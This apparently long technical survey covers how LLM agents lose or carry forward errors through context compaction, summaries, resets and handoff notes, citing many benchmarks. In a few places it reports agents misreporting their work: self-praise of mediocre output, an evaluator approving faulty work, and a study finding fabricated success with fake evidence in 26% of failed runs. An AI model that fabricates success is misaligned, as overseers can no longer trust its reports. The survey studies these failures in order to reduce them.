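A summary can leave out true information, such as a rule or a supplier's name, and it can also contain false information. It may repeat an earlier mistake as fact, omit the evidence that would have exposed the mistake, or add a claim that was not in the original record. The model that continues from the summary often has no other record to compare it with.

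The ledger example shows how repetition and deletion combine. The warehouse started with 100 crates, six stock movements brought the true total to 130, and the model answered 120. Suppose the software compacts the conversation at that point, and the user's next message reports that 12 crates have left.

| Summary | What the model can do with the next message |
|---|---|
| "120 crates in stock." | Answer 108, because nothing in the context contradicts the total |
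| "Opening stock 100. Out 20, in 15, out 10, in 30, out 25, in 40. Total 120." | Answer 108 from the total, or 118 by adding up the movements |
| "Opening stock 100. Out 20, in 15, out 10, in 30, out 25, in 40." | Add up the movements and answer 118, unless it makes a new slip |
| "120 crates in stock. The user wants at least 150, so order 30 more." | Answer 108, and order crates that nobody asked for |

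The wrong total does the most damage when the movements have been deleted. Deleting them can do harm even if the summary leaves out the total, because if the agent has already written 120 in a stock file, nothing in its new context contradicts the file.

### How a guess becomes a fact

In web research, an agent is more likely to carry an error forward through a summary than in arithmetic, because it has to work from guesses. Chen and colleagues describe several cases of this from CompAct-Bench, where twelve models summarised the same unfinished task and one fixed agent continued from each summary.

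In one task, the agent had to find a journalist who had won a particular award. It had spent about thirty rounds on a New York Times writer without finding any sign that she had won it. All twelve summaries named her as the current candidate, yet the agent dropped her within a few steps every time. DeepSeek V4 Pro's summary, for example, listed the award as something still to confirm and noted that there was no evidence for it so far. (Eleven of the twelve summaries still led mostly to wrong answers, because of a mistake at a later step.)

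Another task asked about a school with a Latin name, formed by a merger in the 1990s in a town whose history goes back to the late nineteenth century. In its second round of searches, the agent searched for "gold rush town", although there is no gold rush in the question, and it kept using the phrase. All twelve summaries then treated the gold rush as part of the question. They differed in how they treated Emmanuel College, a candidate from the last search whose name is Hebrew, not Latin. The agent that wrote the original history went on to reject this school and found the right one 31 steps later. GLM 5.3 Flash's summary put Emmanuel College under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent continuing from that summary submitted a wrong answer two steps later. Only two of the twelve summaries led to the right answer, one because the agent found a web page containing the benchmark question.

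Chen and colleagues' labelling scheme wouldn't count the gold rush as a summarising error, because accurately copying the agent's unverified belief distorts nothing. Their counts therefore measure how well a summary matches the history, even if the history was wrong. By that standard, the summaries preserved 69.1% of the items needed to continue, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. A summary presented an open question as settled in 56.7% of the failed runs that stopped early and 46.0% of those that ran out of steps. Chen and colleagues didn't compute these rates for successful runs, so the figures can't show how much such summaries raise the risk of failure.

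The agent's earlier judgements also affect what a summariser deletes. In a third task, the search results contained the correct answer, "Seeker 1", beside made-up spam that the agent had rightly flagged. Nine summaries left the name out, and the other three listed it with the spam. The agent never searched for the name and failed every time, although it had only three steps left to recover.

### What the summariser adds

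Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 summarising prompts from published agent systems and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps as well as a record of events. Compaction with such a prompt therefore involves planning, and the agent can't tell afterwards which lines of the summary came from its tools and which the summariser worked out.

To see how often this happens, Min and Chen ran GPT-5.6 Luna three times on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and office apps. The agent used OpenClaw's summarising method and wrote 667 summaries containing 26,881 entries. Jev, a small judging model that returns a probability instead of text, then estimated how likely each entry was to contain information from a tool's output or the previous summary.

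| Section of the summary | Entries | Without a source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

The two highest figures look worse than they are because the user's original instruction does not count as a source, yet OpenClaw automatically puts it at the top of the pending requests. At one per summary, these instructions could account for 667 of the 1,384 entries in that section, or about half.

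Jev is also too strict. Min and Chen had other models label a sample of decisions and to-dos using hand-written rules and more information than Jev had. Their reported percentages imply that 245 of the 298 entries in their accuracy check had a source, so only about 18% lacked one. At the rates in the table, Jev would flag about 44% of an even mix of decisions and to-dos. Min and Chen do describe their figures as upper bounds.

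In the same sample, entries without a source were correct almost as often as entries with one (90.6% versus 92.2%). Most of those without a source were sensible plans.

The summariser mostly writes decisions and to-dos without a source afresh each time. Only 20.5% of them reappeared in the next summary and 5.3% were still there three summaries later, yet every summary contained about four. But the matching program required nearly identical wording, and OpenClaw prompts the summariser to condense the old summary again instead of copying it. A reworded false belief would therefore count as a new entry, so the true survival rate is probably higher.

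### Failures that follow the summary

Min and Chen also traced failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. Of 44 failures, they set aside nine from a scenario with a faulty answer key. In 29 of the remaining 35, the failing action carried out a specific entry in the summary. Of these entries, 22 had no support in any tool output, three contradicted an output, and four had support.

In 15 of the 29 cases, the summariser changed the meaning of the task when restating it. One user asked the agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into a to-do to send "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including those the friend hadn't asked for. In five cases the summariser invented something to report at the end. Only six of the 29 involved an earlier choice by the agent or a partial result that the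 summary presented as complete. In this experiment, the summariser introduced more errors than it carried forward.

The 35 failures came from only ten scenarios, and one scenario produced nine of them. If each kind of failure is counted once per scenario, 15 of 19 followed an entry. The tracing also covers only failed runs, and agents presumably follow their summaries when they succeed too. Removing the entries and rerunning the tasks is a better test of whether the entries cause failures.

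### Removing entries that have no source

Min and Chen's filter checks each new summary before the agent sees it. The software splits the summary into entries and uses a keyword search to find the passages in the tool outputs that best match each one. Jev receives all the entries and passages in a single request and estimates the probability that each entry has a source. The software deletes every entry below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The next compaction starts from the shortened summary.

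The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs. OfficeBench is a set of office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and email.

| Test and model | No compaction | Summary | Filtered summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

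The filter gained between 2.1 and 8.9 points. On AppWorld it recovered 62% of the loss from compaction for GPT-5.6 Luna and 39% for MiniMax-M3, leaving them 5.4 and 11.3 points below a full history. In the last row, even the unfiltered summary did better than no compaction, so the filter had no loss to recover. The filter's gains on OfficeBench amount to five and two of its 95 tasks. The average success rate rose by 1.1 to 5.3 points in three settings and fell by one point in the fourth.

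Entries without a source are about as accurate as the others, so the filter must help for another reason. The user's instruction stays in the context throughout these tests, so deleting a correct restatement of it does little harm, while deleting a wrong one makes the agent rely on the original words. In one task, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summariser misread this as an instruction to leave meditation out, but the log records every habit as yes or no. The agent deleted the line and failed in two of three runs. When the filter removed that entry, the agent set meditation to "no" and succeeded in all three runs.

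The same filter could do serious harm in software that replaces the user's request with the summary, because it might delete the only remaining copy of a constraint. Min and Chen didn't test conversations with several user messages, all of which would have to count as sources. They also forced compaction at 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, far earlier than a real agent would need it.

The judge has to be a separate model, or at least a reliable one. When Min and Chen had the summarising model judge its own entries, the results were slightly better than with Jev as the judge in one setting, but worse than with no filter in the other three. On repeated identical requests, the self-judge changed its answer on 8.6% of entries, compared with 2.1% for Jev.

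Finding the source is harder when the evidence is spread over a long history. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 notes that agents had saved from long conversations. Of the notes that seemed unsupported by the passages they cited, about 60% had support elsewhere in the history. After this wider search, 17% to 21% of all the notes remained unsupported. The three models used as checkers still accepted 59% to 89% of these.

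A note can also combine true facts into a false one. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence for the move, the job and the connection between them. Min and Chen's filter checks only whether an entry contains information from a source, so an entry that adds a wrong conclusion to a real observation can pass. Four of the 29 entries behind the traced failures did have support.

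### Letting a program keep the state

A program that never reads the model's replies could also compute the ledger's total. Şenol tested this in 100-turn conversations about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory containers and project milestones. Each user message changes the state, for example by reporting a delivery, and asks a question about it. A solver computes the correct answer to each question.

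GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through 30 conversations twice, once with the full history in context and once with only the current message and the exact state after the previous turn, as calculated by the solver. To control for difficulty, Şenol matched the questions to each model in advance and compared early and late turns at the same difficulty level.

| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Solver's state, turns 21–100 |
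|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Models that read the full history answered about 60% of questions correctly at the start but only about 10% after turn 20. Averaged over all 100 turns, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher with the solver's state than with the full history. Accuracy fell just as steeply in conversations where the questions stayed easy throughout. In those conversations, the models answered 10 to 14% of the later questions correctly with the full history and 82 to 86% with the solver's state.

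These gains are an upper bound on what a summary could achieve, because the solver is not a summariser. It knows in advance which quantities matter, and it never makes a mistake. The models still got about a third of the later questions wrong with its help, but none of those wrong answers entered the next context. A model that kept its own ledger would have to live with its slips. If it updated the ledger correctly 97% of the time and never fixed an earlier mistake, the chance that the whole ledger was right would be 0.97ⁿ after *n* updates, or 54% after 20 and 5% after 100. (In a ledger with many lines, a slip would spoil only the questions about that line.)

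The solver's state also shortened the context, removed the earlier replies and supplied a correct total, all at once. Şenol ran no version with only the user's turns, so it isn't clear how much of the collapse came from the model's own mistakes. The three models are also weak by current standards, and even the hardest questions were too easy to test a stronger one, Gemma 4 31B, with this design. The method suits stock counts, budgets and schedules, where a program can calculate the state, but not literature searches, where no solver can keep it.

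### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

Where no program can calculate the state, the agent's own behaviour offers another check. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Slipstream* that once a summary replaces the history, every later step depends on it, so an agent with a faulty summary acts consistently with the fault. Their system lets the agent continue with the full history while another call writes the summary. The agent takes two to four more steps on average before the summary is ready, without having seen it.

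A judge, by default the same model as the agent, then checks whether the summary contains the facts the agent relied on in those steps and supports the same plan. If so, the agent switches to the summary, with the extra steps attached. Otherwise, the software first repairs the summary using the judge's diagnosis and the extra steps.

In one coding task, the agent had to remove calls to a function from one file but leave them in another. The summary misstated this as an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and an agent without the check broke the program. An agent still working from the full history would have left the second file alone and started testing, which would have exposed the fault.

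*Slipstream* tests its method with two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B, on software repairs and web searches at three compaction thresholds. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary compaction in all twelve combinations, by 2.6 to 8.8 points on repairs and 1.3 to 4.6 on searches. The largest gain was on repairs with Qwen, where accuracy rose from 22.0% to 30.8%. The runs also took 11 to 40% less time, because the agent no longer waited for its summaries.

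The check seems to cause the gain in accuracy. When Chen, Pan and colleagues kept the parallel summarising but accepted every summary, the runs were faster than with ordinary compaction but hardly more accurate. A smaller judge worked nearly as well as the default, and sometimes better. The judge rejected only 1.0 to 3.5% of summaries in the searches and 5.4 to 8.5% in the repairs. But a long task involves several compactions, so the share of tasks affected by a bad summary can be much larger.

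Errors from a bad summary usually show up within a few steps. When a summary misled the agent, the first sign appeared within two steps in all the web searches and within three steps in 88% of the repairs. But if a summary omits a rule that matters only at the end of a job, the omission could still go unnoticed.

About 90% of the failures that Chen, Pan and colleagues attribute to compaction came from omissions, whereas most of those Min and Chen attribute to it came from entries the summariser had added. Differences between the tests may explain part of this gap. An agent in AppWorld can look up a lost fact again, so omissions harm it less than they would harm an agent whose search results exist only in its context.

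Another version of this check happens before the agent goes into use. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, restored the apps to their state at 590 compactions and let the agent continue from each point both with and without the new summary. With the summary, the agent's first action was blocked or failed about 11 more times per hundred. Their method uses these comparisons to choose between summarising prompts, so it adds no checking during the job itself.

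Both versions judge a summary against the agent's behaviour with its full history, which may contain the mistake. In the ledger example, an agent with the full history would subtract 12 from 120 and answer 108. A judge comparing the summary with that step would accept "120 crates" and might reject "130 crates", even though 130 is right. This check keeps the summariser from adding errors, but it also helps preserve errors the agent has already made.

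### When a summary breaks an error

Whether an error survives depends mainly on where the summary gets its information. A summary stops the error when it takes the state from a source other than the model's wrong reply, such as a program's calculation, a tool's output or the user's messages. It can also do so by keeping the evidence or by recording a claim as unconfirmed, as the agent's quick rejection of the wrong journalist suggests. A summary that keeps the model's conclusion but drops the evidence carries the error forward.

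Once an error is in a summary, later compactions make it look better founded. Min and Chen count the previous summary as a source, which is part of the reason the share of entries without a source fell from 29.2% in the first summary to 12.6% from the third onwards. Their filter has the same weakness, because if "120 crates" gets through once, the judge can find it in the previous summary at every later check.

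Going back to the original record each time avoids this. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied notes that an agent keeps from one task to the next. They gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without notes. The model still solved all 19 when it wrote its notes from all the solutions in one pass, but only 52.6% after ten rounds of revising them puzzle by puzzle. The solutions contained no mistakes, so the revisions must have introduced the errors.

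More capable models also eventually got worse when they managed their own notes. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of a larger set of puzzles without notes, 80% at its best with them and 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 40% without notes, rose to 58% with them and then fell to 48%. These notes hold general lessons, which may go wrong more easily than a record of one job.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts the same pattern for summaries in general, with errors growing ever faster when each summary replaces the record and staying flat when the agent can consult the original. But the saved histories in the tests by Salle and colleagues suggest that access alone isn't enough, because an agent that trusts "120 crates" has no reason to check the original.

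## How much history should an agent's next attempt receive?

Clearing an agent's context doesn't undo its file edits, database changes, messages or orders, so its mistakes can persist after a reset. Suppose the agent in the warehouse example keeps its count in a stock file and has instructions to hold at least 150 crates. After its slip, it writes 120 in the file instead of 130 and orders 30 crates to reach 150. The user then resets it. The new agent reads 120, subtracts the 12 crates that leave next, writes 108 and orders another 42. The warehouse actually has 118 crates with 30 on the way, so it needed only two more, and it will end up with 190.

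The new agent's arithmetic is correct, but nothing in its context shows that the file is wrong or that an order has already gone out. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives other examples of such damage, including deleted files, corrupted settings and contaminated databases. *Loop Engineering* (2026) lists duplicate effects among the failures that recurred in long-running coding work. A resumed run may propose the same code change twice or deploy a program again. Anyone who resets an agent therefore has to decide what to tell the next attempt about the last one, and whether to also restore the files.

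### Starting from a failed run

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test of how well agents recover from another agent's failed attempt. Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, had the weak model GPT-4o-mini attempt jobs from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer. It then started five other models from the points where the failed runs had ended. The five averaged 26.3% on Terminal-Bench from a clean start and 11.2% when they had to recover.

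Letta then varied what the new agent received. Some agents got only the altered environment, some also got a summary of the failed run's actions, and others got the environment and the full list of actions. Agents given only the environment did clearly worse than agents with a clean start. Those also given the summary did worse still, and those given the full history scored lowest. Letta published only this ranking, not the scores, so the size of each difference is unknown.

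The models also ranked differently at recovery than from a clean start. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best clean-start score, 34.8%, but came third at recovery, while GPT-5 scored 20.2% from a clean start and came first at recovery. The paper version, *Recovery-Bench*, concludes that recovering from mistakes is a separate ability. A change in ranking among five models is weak evidence for that, but it suggests that developers shouldn't choose a model for repair work by its clean-start score.

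The fall from 26.3% to 11.2% probably overstates the damage. GPT-4o-mini failed every task in the recovery set, so those tasks are probably harder than average. If the clean score covers all of Terminal-Bench, some of the fall comes from the difference in difficulty. The comparison between the three kinds of handoff doesn't have this problem.

### Resuming after an interruption

Agents also stop when they have made no mistake, because a user steps in, a tool crashes or the context fills up. *ContinuityBench* (2026) tested this case by interrupting an agent at a chosen point in a task and having an agent resume from the live environment with no earlier context, with a structured summary, or with the summary and the full action history. It used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on tasks from Terminal-Bench, AppWorld and tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Interruption lowered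 average success from 41.7% to 28.0%.

The summary alone beat the summary plus full history in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and type of interruption. If each combination were a coin flip, a split at least that uneven would occur about 48% of the time. The extra history therefore brought no dependable gain, but the result is no reason to prefer the summary for accuracy either. *ContinuityBench* identifies over-steering, in which richer context pushes the agent off course, as one type of failure.

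KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, ran a larger test on 75 real software bugs and found that the full history did best. The open model Qwen3.6-27B started each repair. KC and Budathoki froze the code after the model's first edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test, giving 181 points to resume from. At each point, three successor models took over the same files with one of four kinds of handoff. The structured notes had fixed fields, some of which a program filled in from the logs. The table gives the percentage of bugs solved, with the median number of actions and tool results in brackets.

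| Successor | Files only | Full trace | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.4 (99) | 52.5 (41) | 51.4 (53) | 50.8 (55) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 42.5 (49) | 49.2 (21) | 44.2 (33) | 43.6 (39) |
| Devstral Small 2 | 34.3 (175) | 49.2 (73) | 43.6 (123) | 44.8 (125) |

The full trace raised the solved rate significantly for all three successors, while the notes did so only for Devstral, the weakest. Every kind of handoff saved work, because a successor with only the files had to rediscover what the first agent had changed and tested. The trace made the first prompt about nine times longer than the notes did (a median of 87,000 characters against roughly 10,000), yet it still cut the total number of tokens read by at least half. (The totals leave out the cost of writing the notes.)

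The summary helped Devstral mainly by keeping it from breaking finished fixes. In 61 of the 181 cases, the frozen code already fixed the bug, and the successor only had to leave it alone. Devstral kept 77.0% of these fixes when it had only the files and 98.4% with a summary. The published rates imply that the summary gave Devstral 17 more solved cases in total, 13 of them fixes it would otherwise have broken. On the 110 unfinished repairs, the summary added only three.

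Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, also found that a full history is best for continuing unfinished work. They had six models take over 739 constructed tasks. In some, for example, the first agent has already updated a customer's address, and the successor shouldn't do it again. GPT-5.4 met every requirement on 44.7% of tasks when it saw only the most recent part of the transcript, 52.1% with a structured record of the same length, and 57.9% with the full transcript. The order was the same for all six models on this measure. But the tasks favour a long history, because Li, Maeda and colleagues chose ones that depend on the earlier conversation, and the histories contain few mistakes to copy.

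### Why full history helps in one test and hurts in another

The most likely explanation is the quality of the work that the history records. In Recovery-Bench, every history ends in failure and comes from a much weaker model. Such a history draws the next agent towards the old approach, much as a wrong draft does to a model solving a maths problem. An interrupted run, by contrast, was often going well when it stopped. In *Handoff Debt*, a third of the histories already contained a working repair, and the next agent benefited from trusting them.

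*Handoff Debt* includes ten cases in which the first agent had broken something that used to work. With only the files, Qwen repaired four of these, and Gemma and Devstral repaired none. With the full trace, they repaired eight, four and four, respectively. Ten cases are too few for firm conclusions, but they show how damage can persist when the next agent can't see its cause. The files don't show which edit broke the program, but a trace does if it includes a test that passed before the edit and failed after it.

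The tests differ in other ways that could matter. KC and Budathoki told every successor to treat the handoff as historical notes and to check the code before relying on it. Their first agent was about as capable as the ones that took over, and their models are newer than Letta's. None of these experiments varied only whether the first run had failed or been cut short.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that some practitioners leave failed actions in the context so that the model sees what failed and doesn't repeat it. This also keeps the discount that providers give on unchanged text. A reset with no record of the failures loses that discount, and the new agent may retry an approach that has already failed.

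### Restoring the files as well

If the agent has damaged files, the software can restore them. Zhuang and colleagues' AgentRewind saves the context and the working folder together before each of the agent's decisions. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier point and writes a short memory of what it has learned, such as a hypothesis that proved false. The software restores the context and the files to that point, adds the memory, and lets the agent continue.

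Zhuang and colleagues compared AgentRewind with other strategies on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist. After each submission, the agent learned only the first item it had failed. When the agents carried on from their current state after a failure, GPT-5.4 solved 62.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 mini solved 33.7%. Both models did better when the software restored the original files after a failure and passed on lessons from earlier attempts, and they did best with AgentRewind. The runs had no limit on time or tokens, so some of the gain from the methods that retry may come from extra attempts. But the agents that carried on stopped improving early, so more time in the same damaged state would probably not have helped them much.

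Restoring the environment without passing on a lesson does little. In *Travel Back To Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let agents rewind in two puzzle games and two simulated worlds, with a fixed budget of 60 model calls. The table shows the success rates of an agent with a plain prompt and no special training.

| | MineSweeper | Sokoban | ALFWorld (household tasks) | ScienceWorld (experiments) |
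|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewinding | 3.5 | 6.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 |
| Rewinding | 3.1 | 5.5 | 34.2 | 7.2 |
| Up to three attempts, with a written reflection | 5.2 | 9.0 | 40.1 | 11.0 |

Ye and colleagues then trained a model to decide when to rewind and to write useful reflections. On MineSweeper, it succeeded 58.8% of the time without rewinding, 63.5% with rewinding, and 95.3% with up to three attempts guided by reflections. MineSweeper suits this method unusually well because an abandoned attempt can reveal where a mine lies, and the board stays the same on the next try. An agent may learn much less from a failed software repair.

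Some of what looks like learning from a failure may come from advice that the agent should have had at the start. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), two small models wrote programs to control a robot. Each retry started from the original scene, and the model couldn't see the failed program. Feedback about the type of failure, such as a missing grasp, led to success within five retries in 85.3% of 252 failed cases, compared with 68.3% for plain retries. But a fixed set of instructions, given from the first attempt, achieved about the same overall success with fewer tokens.

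Another limit of rewinding is that AgentRewind restores the working folder but can't undo network requests or changes in outside services. In the warehouse example, it could restore the stock file, but the 30 crates would still arrive. *Work Agents* (2026) adds that an outside action may succeed before the agent has recorded the confirmation, so a resumed agent should check whether the action went through before trying again.

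### Anthropic's resets and its separate evaluator

In March 2026 Anthropic published Prithvi Rajasekaran's account of a harness, the software that controls what a model reads and when it runs, for getting Claude to build whole applications over several hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix this, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history. Anthropic therefore cleared the context entirely and started a new agent with a handoff note. This used more tokens, took longer, and depended on the note containing everything the next agent needed.

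Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, describe how the resets worked. An initial agent turned the user's request into a list of features, each marked as failing, and wrote a progress file and a script to start the application. Each new session read the progress file, ran the script and a quick test to check whether the previous session had left the application broken, and then built one failing feature. It tested the feature in a browser, saved the code and only then marked the feature as passing.

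The other problem was that agents praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. Rajasekaran gave the judging to a separate evaluator, which clicked through the running application as a user would and sent back a list of faults. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, decided they weren't serious and approved the work anyway. Stopping this took several rounds of changes to its prompt. Rajasekaran still found it much easier to make a separate evaluator strict than to make the builder critical of itself. Anthropic also tried showing the evaluator the builder's working history, but according to Prabaker and Wilson, the team preferred a structured handoff because the evaluator can pick up misplaced confidence from the builder's reasoning.

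Rajasekaran compared two agent designs by asking each for a program for making video games. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 working alone produced an application that looked finished, but the game didn't respond to the keyboard. A harness with a planner, a builder and an evaluator produced an application whose game could be played. The harness took about six hours and $200, according to Prabaker and Wilson, and cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent. Rajasekaran ran each design once on a single request and judged the results himself. The planner also expanded the request into 16 features, so the comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed. It doesn't test resets either, because neither design used them.

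By then Anthropic had dropped the resets. Opus 4.5 no longer rushed to finish, so the builder worked in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) says that the resets "had become dead weight". Prabaker dates the change to the next model, Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran also stopped dividing the work into single features and ran the evaluator only after the builder had finished. The new harness built a music production program in about four hours for $124. Its evaluator still found important gaps, such as a record button that captured no sound. Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when the task is beyond what the model can do reliably alone.

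These accounts show that a remedy can be useful because of a fault in one generation of models. They do not compare resets with compaction in a controlled experiment, and Anthropic changed the models and the harness at the same time. Prabaker and Wilson still recommend structured records for continuous sessions, because compaction summaries lose information and drift.

Anthropic's current service offers a compromise between passing on the history and withholding it. It keeps a complete log of the session outside the context, and the agent can fetch any part of it, such as the events just before a particular action. But in the compaction experiments described earlier, agents gained nothing from a saved copy of their history, so the note probably has to tell the agent which part of the log to read.

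### What to put in a handoff note

A note for the warehouse agent could be short:

> Stock is 130 crates, added up from the delivery log after the 40 arrived. The stock file shows 120 because of an addition error. The supplier has confirmed an order for 30 crates, so it should not be sent again. The user wants at least 150 in stock. The file still needs to be corrected, and then the 12 crates that left today need to be recorded.

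With this note, the next agent would calculate that 118 are in stock, count the 30 on their way and order two. The note leaves out the conversation in which the mistake occurred, but it includes a warning that the file is wrong and the log that proves it. The experiments support some parts of such a note better than others.

| Part of the note | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Current state and how someone checked it | Partial: structured notes changed the solved rate by −1 to +4 points after a first edit and by +4 to +15 once there was a test result |
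| The user's constraints | Good: a separate list of constraints worked well in the compaction tests described earlier |
| Finished actions | Partial: structured records beat recent transcripts of equal length for most models, but no test isolates this part |
| What failed, and the evidence | Mixed: short lessons helped in AgentRewind, while summaries of a failed run's actions hurt in Recovery-Bench |
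| A dated work log and a description of the files | Anthropic's practice only |

Structured notes had almost no effect in *Handoff Debt* when the first agent had only edited the code, because there was no test result to pass on. Running a test may therefore be the most useful thing an agent can do before a reset. The note should also include the exact command, since KC and Budathoki found that some notes were broadly correct but left out the command or warning that the next edit depended on. In one case, successors given the full trace or a summary fixed the bug, but one given structured notes failed because the notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed.

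An agent's own report of success is weak evidence. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that they fabricated success, with fake evidence, in 26% of failed runs. Honest agents can also misread a signal. In an example from *Loop Engineering*, a deployment service returns a success code, which proves that it accepted the request but not that the new version is running. A program should therefore fill in as much of the note as it can from logs and test results, as one did for some fields in *Handoff Debt*.

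A record of a failure has to help the next agent decide what to do. An agent that reads only "The payment call failed" can't tell whether to repeat the call, correct a value, or stop and tell the user. *Same Error, Different Recovery* sorts tool errors by which of these responses they need and has the software attach a sentence with the right one. The record should label a guess at the cause as a guess, since KC and Budathoki saw successor agents follow a predecessor's mistaken interpretation instead of rechecking the code.

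Even a correct note can go out of date. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent reads that a shop offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the limit to 50, and the agent wrongly tells a customer that an order of 60 doesn't qualify. A new agent that reads the current limit from the settings file would get this right, but one given the note "free shipping from 100" could repeat the error. For values that can change, the note should name the file where the agent can read them.

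## How can a system tell when to reset?

A good handoff note does little if the reset comes at the wrong time. In the warehouse chat, a reset after the fifth message would discard correct totals, and one after the agent has ordered 30 crates would come too late to stop the order. Users can decide when to reset, but an agent working alone needs a trigger, a rule that starts the reset or compaction automatically. The table shows how the main kinds of trigger would handle the wrong total of 120.

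| Trigger | What sets it off | Would it remove the wrong 120? |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | The context reaches a set length | No, because a few short messages are far below any limit |
| Fixed interval | A set number of turns or tokens has passed | Only by luck |
| Uncertainty | The model's predictions become less certain | Only if the model hesitates |
| Failure monitor | Another model predicts that the run will fail | Only if the run looks like the failures it learned from |
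| Kind of request | The new message doesn't need the earlier replies | Yes, if the rule recognises that the user's stock entries are enough |
| The model's own choice | The model judges that it has reached a good stopping point | Not necessarily, since its summary may repeat 120 |

### Counting tokens or turns

Most agent programs use a token limit. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes the trade-off in setting it. A low limit keeps the context short, but the agent stops more often to summarise and may lose more information. A high limit preserves more of the history but slows down each reply.

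A system that resets only when a conversation reaches a set length will miss an early mistake in a short one. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* tested a method that condenses the history once it passes a set length. The method acted in only 6 of 107 conversations about database queries. When set to act sooner, it reached 47.7% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for the full history.

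Resetting at fixed intervals can interrupt good work. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the small model Qwen3-4B summarised its work on competition maths every 16,000 tokens and continued from the summary. These restarts turned 1,486 wrong answers into right ones and 1,009 right answers into wrong ones. Skipping the summary whenever the current answer was right would have raised accuracy from 41.4% to 52.9%. No real system could follow that rule, because it needs the answer key, but the difference gives an idea of how much bad timing reduces accuracy.

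### ERGO and the model's uncertainty

A system could instead reset when the model becomes unsure. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, do this by measuring entropy. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability *p* to every token it could write next. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

H = −Σ p log p

Suppose the model is about to write a stock total. In one reply it gives 0.90 to one number and 0.05 to each of two others. In the next reply it gives the three candidates 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the entropies are

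H₁ = 0.095 + 0.150 + 0.150 ≈ 0.39

H₂ = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03

ERGO averages the entropy over all the tokens in a reply and subtracts the average for the previous reply. If both replies have 20 tokens and only one token's entropy changes, rising by 0.64, the average rises by 0.64 / 20, or about 0.03. The threshold for a reset is 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.3 for GPT-4o, so this rise would be just enough to reset Llama and far too small to reset GPT-4o.

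Khalid and colleagues set each threshold using about 80 examples from maths conversations. GPT-4.1 solves about 90% of such problems in a single message, so they chose a threshold that only the largest 10% of its entropy rises would exceed. They used the same threshold for every kind of task.

When the rise exceeds the threshold, the model receives all the user's messages so far and rewrites them as one prompt. A new instance of the model, with no access to the conversation, answers that prompt. The conversation then continues from the rewritten prompt and the new answer.

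Across five models, ERGO raised scores on five of the sharded tasks by an average of 56.6% over ordinary sharded conversations. GPT-4o rose from 51.4 to 75.6 out of 100, close to the 79.2 it scored when given the whole instruction in one message. Near-best scores rose by 24.7%, and the gap between good and bad runs shrank by 35.3%.

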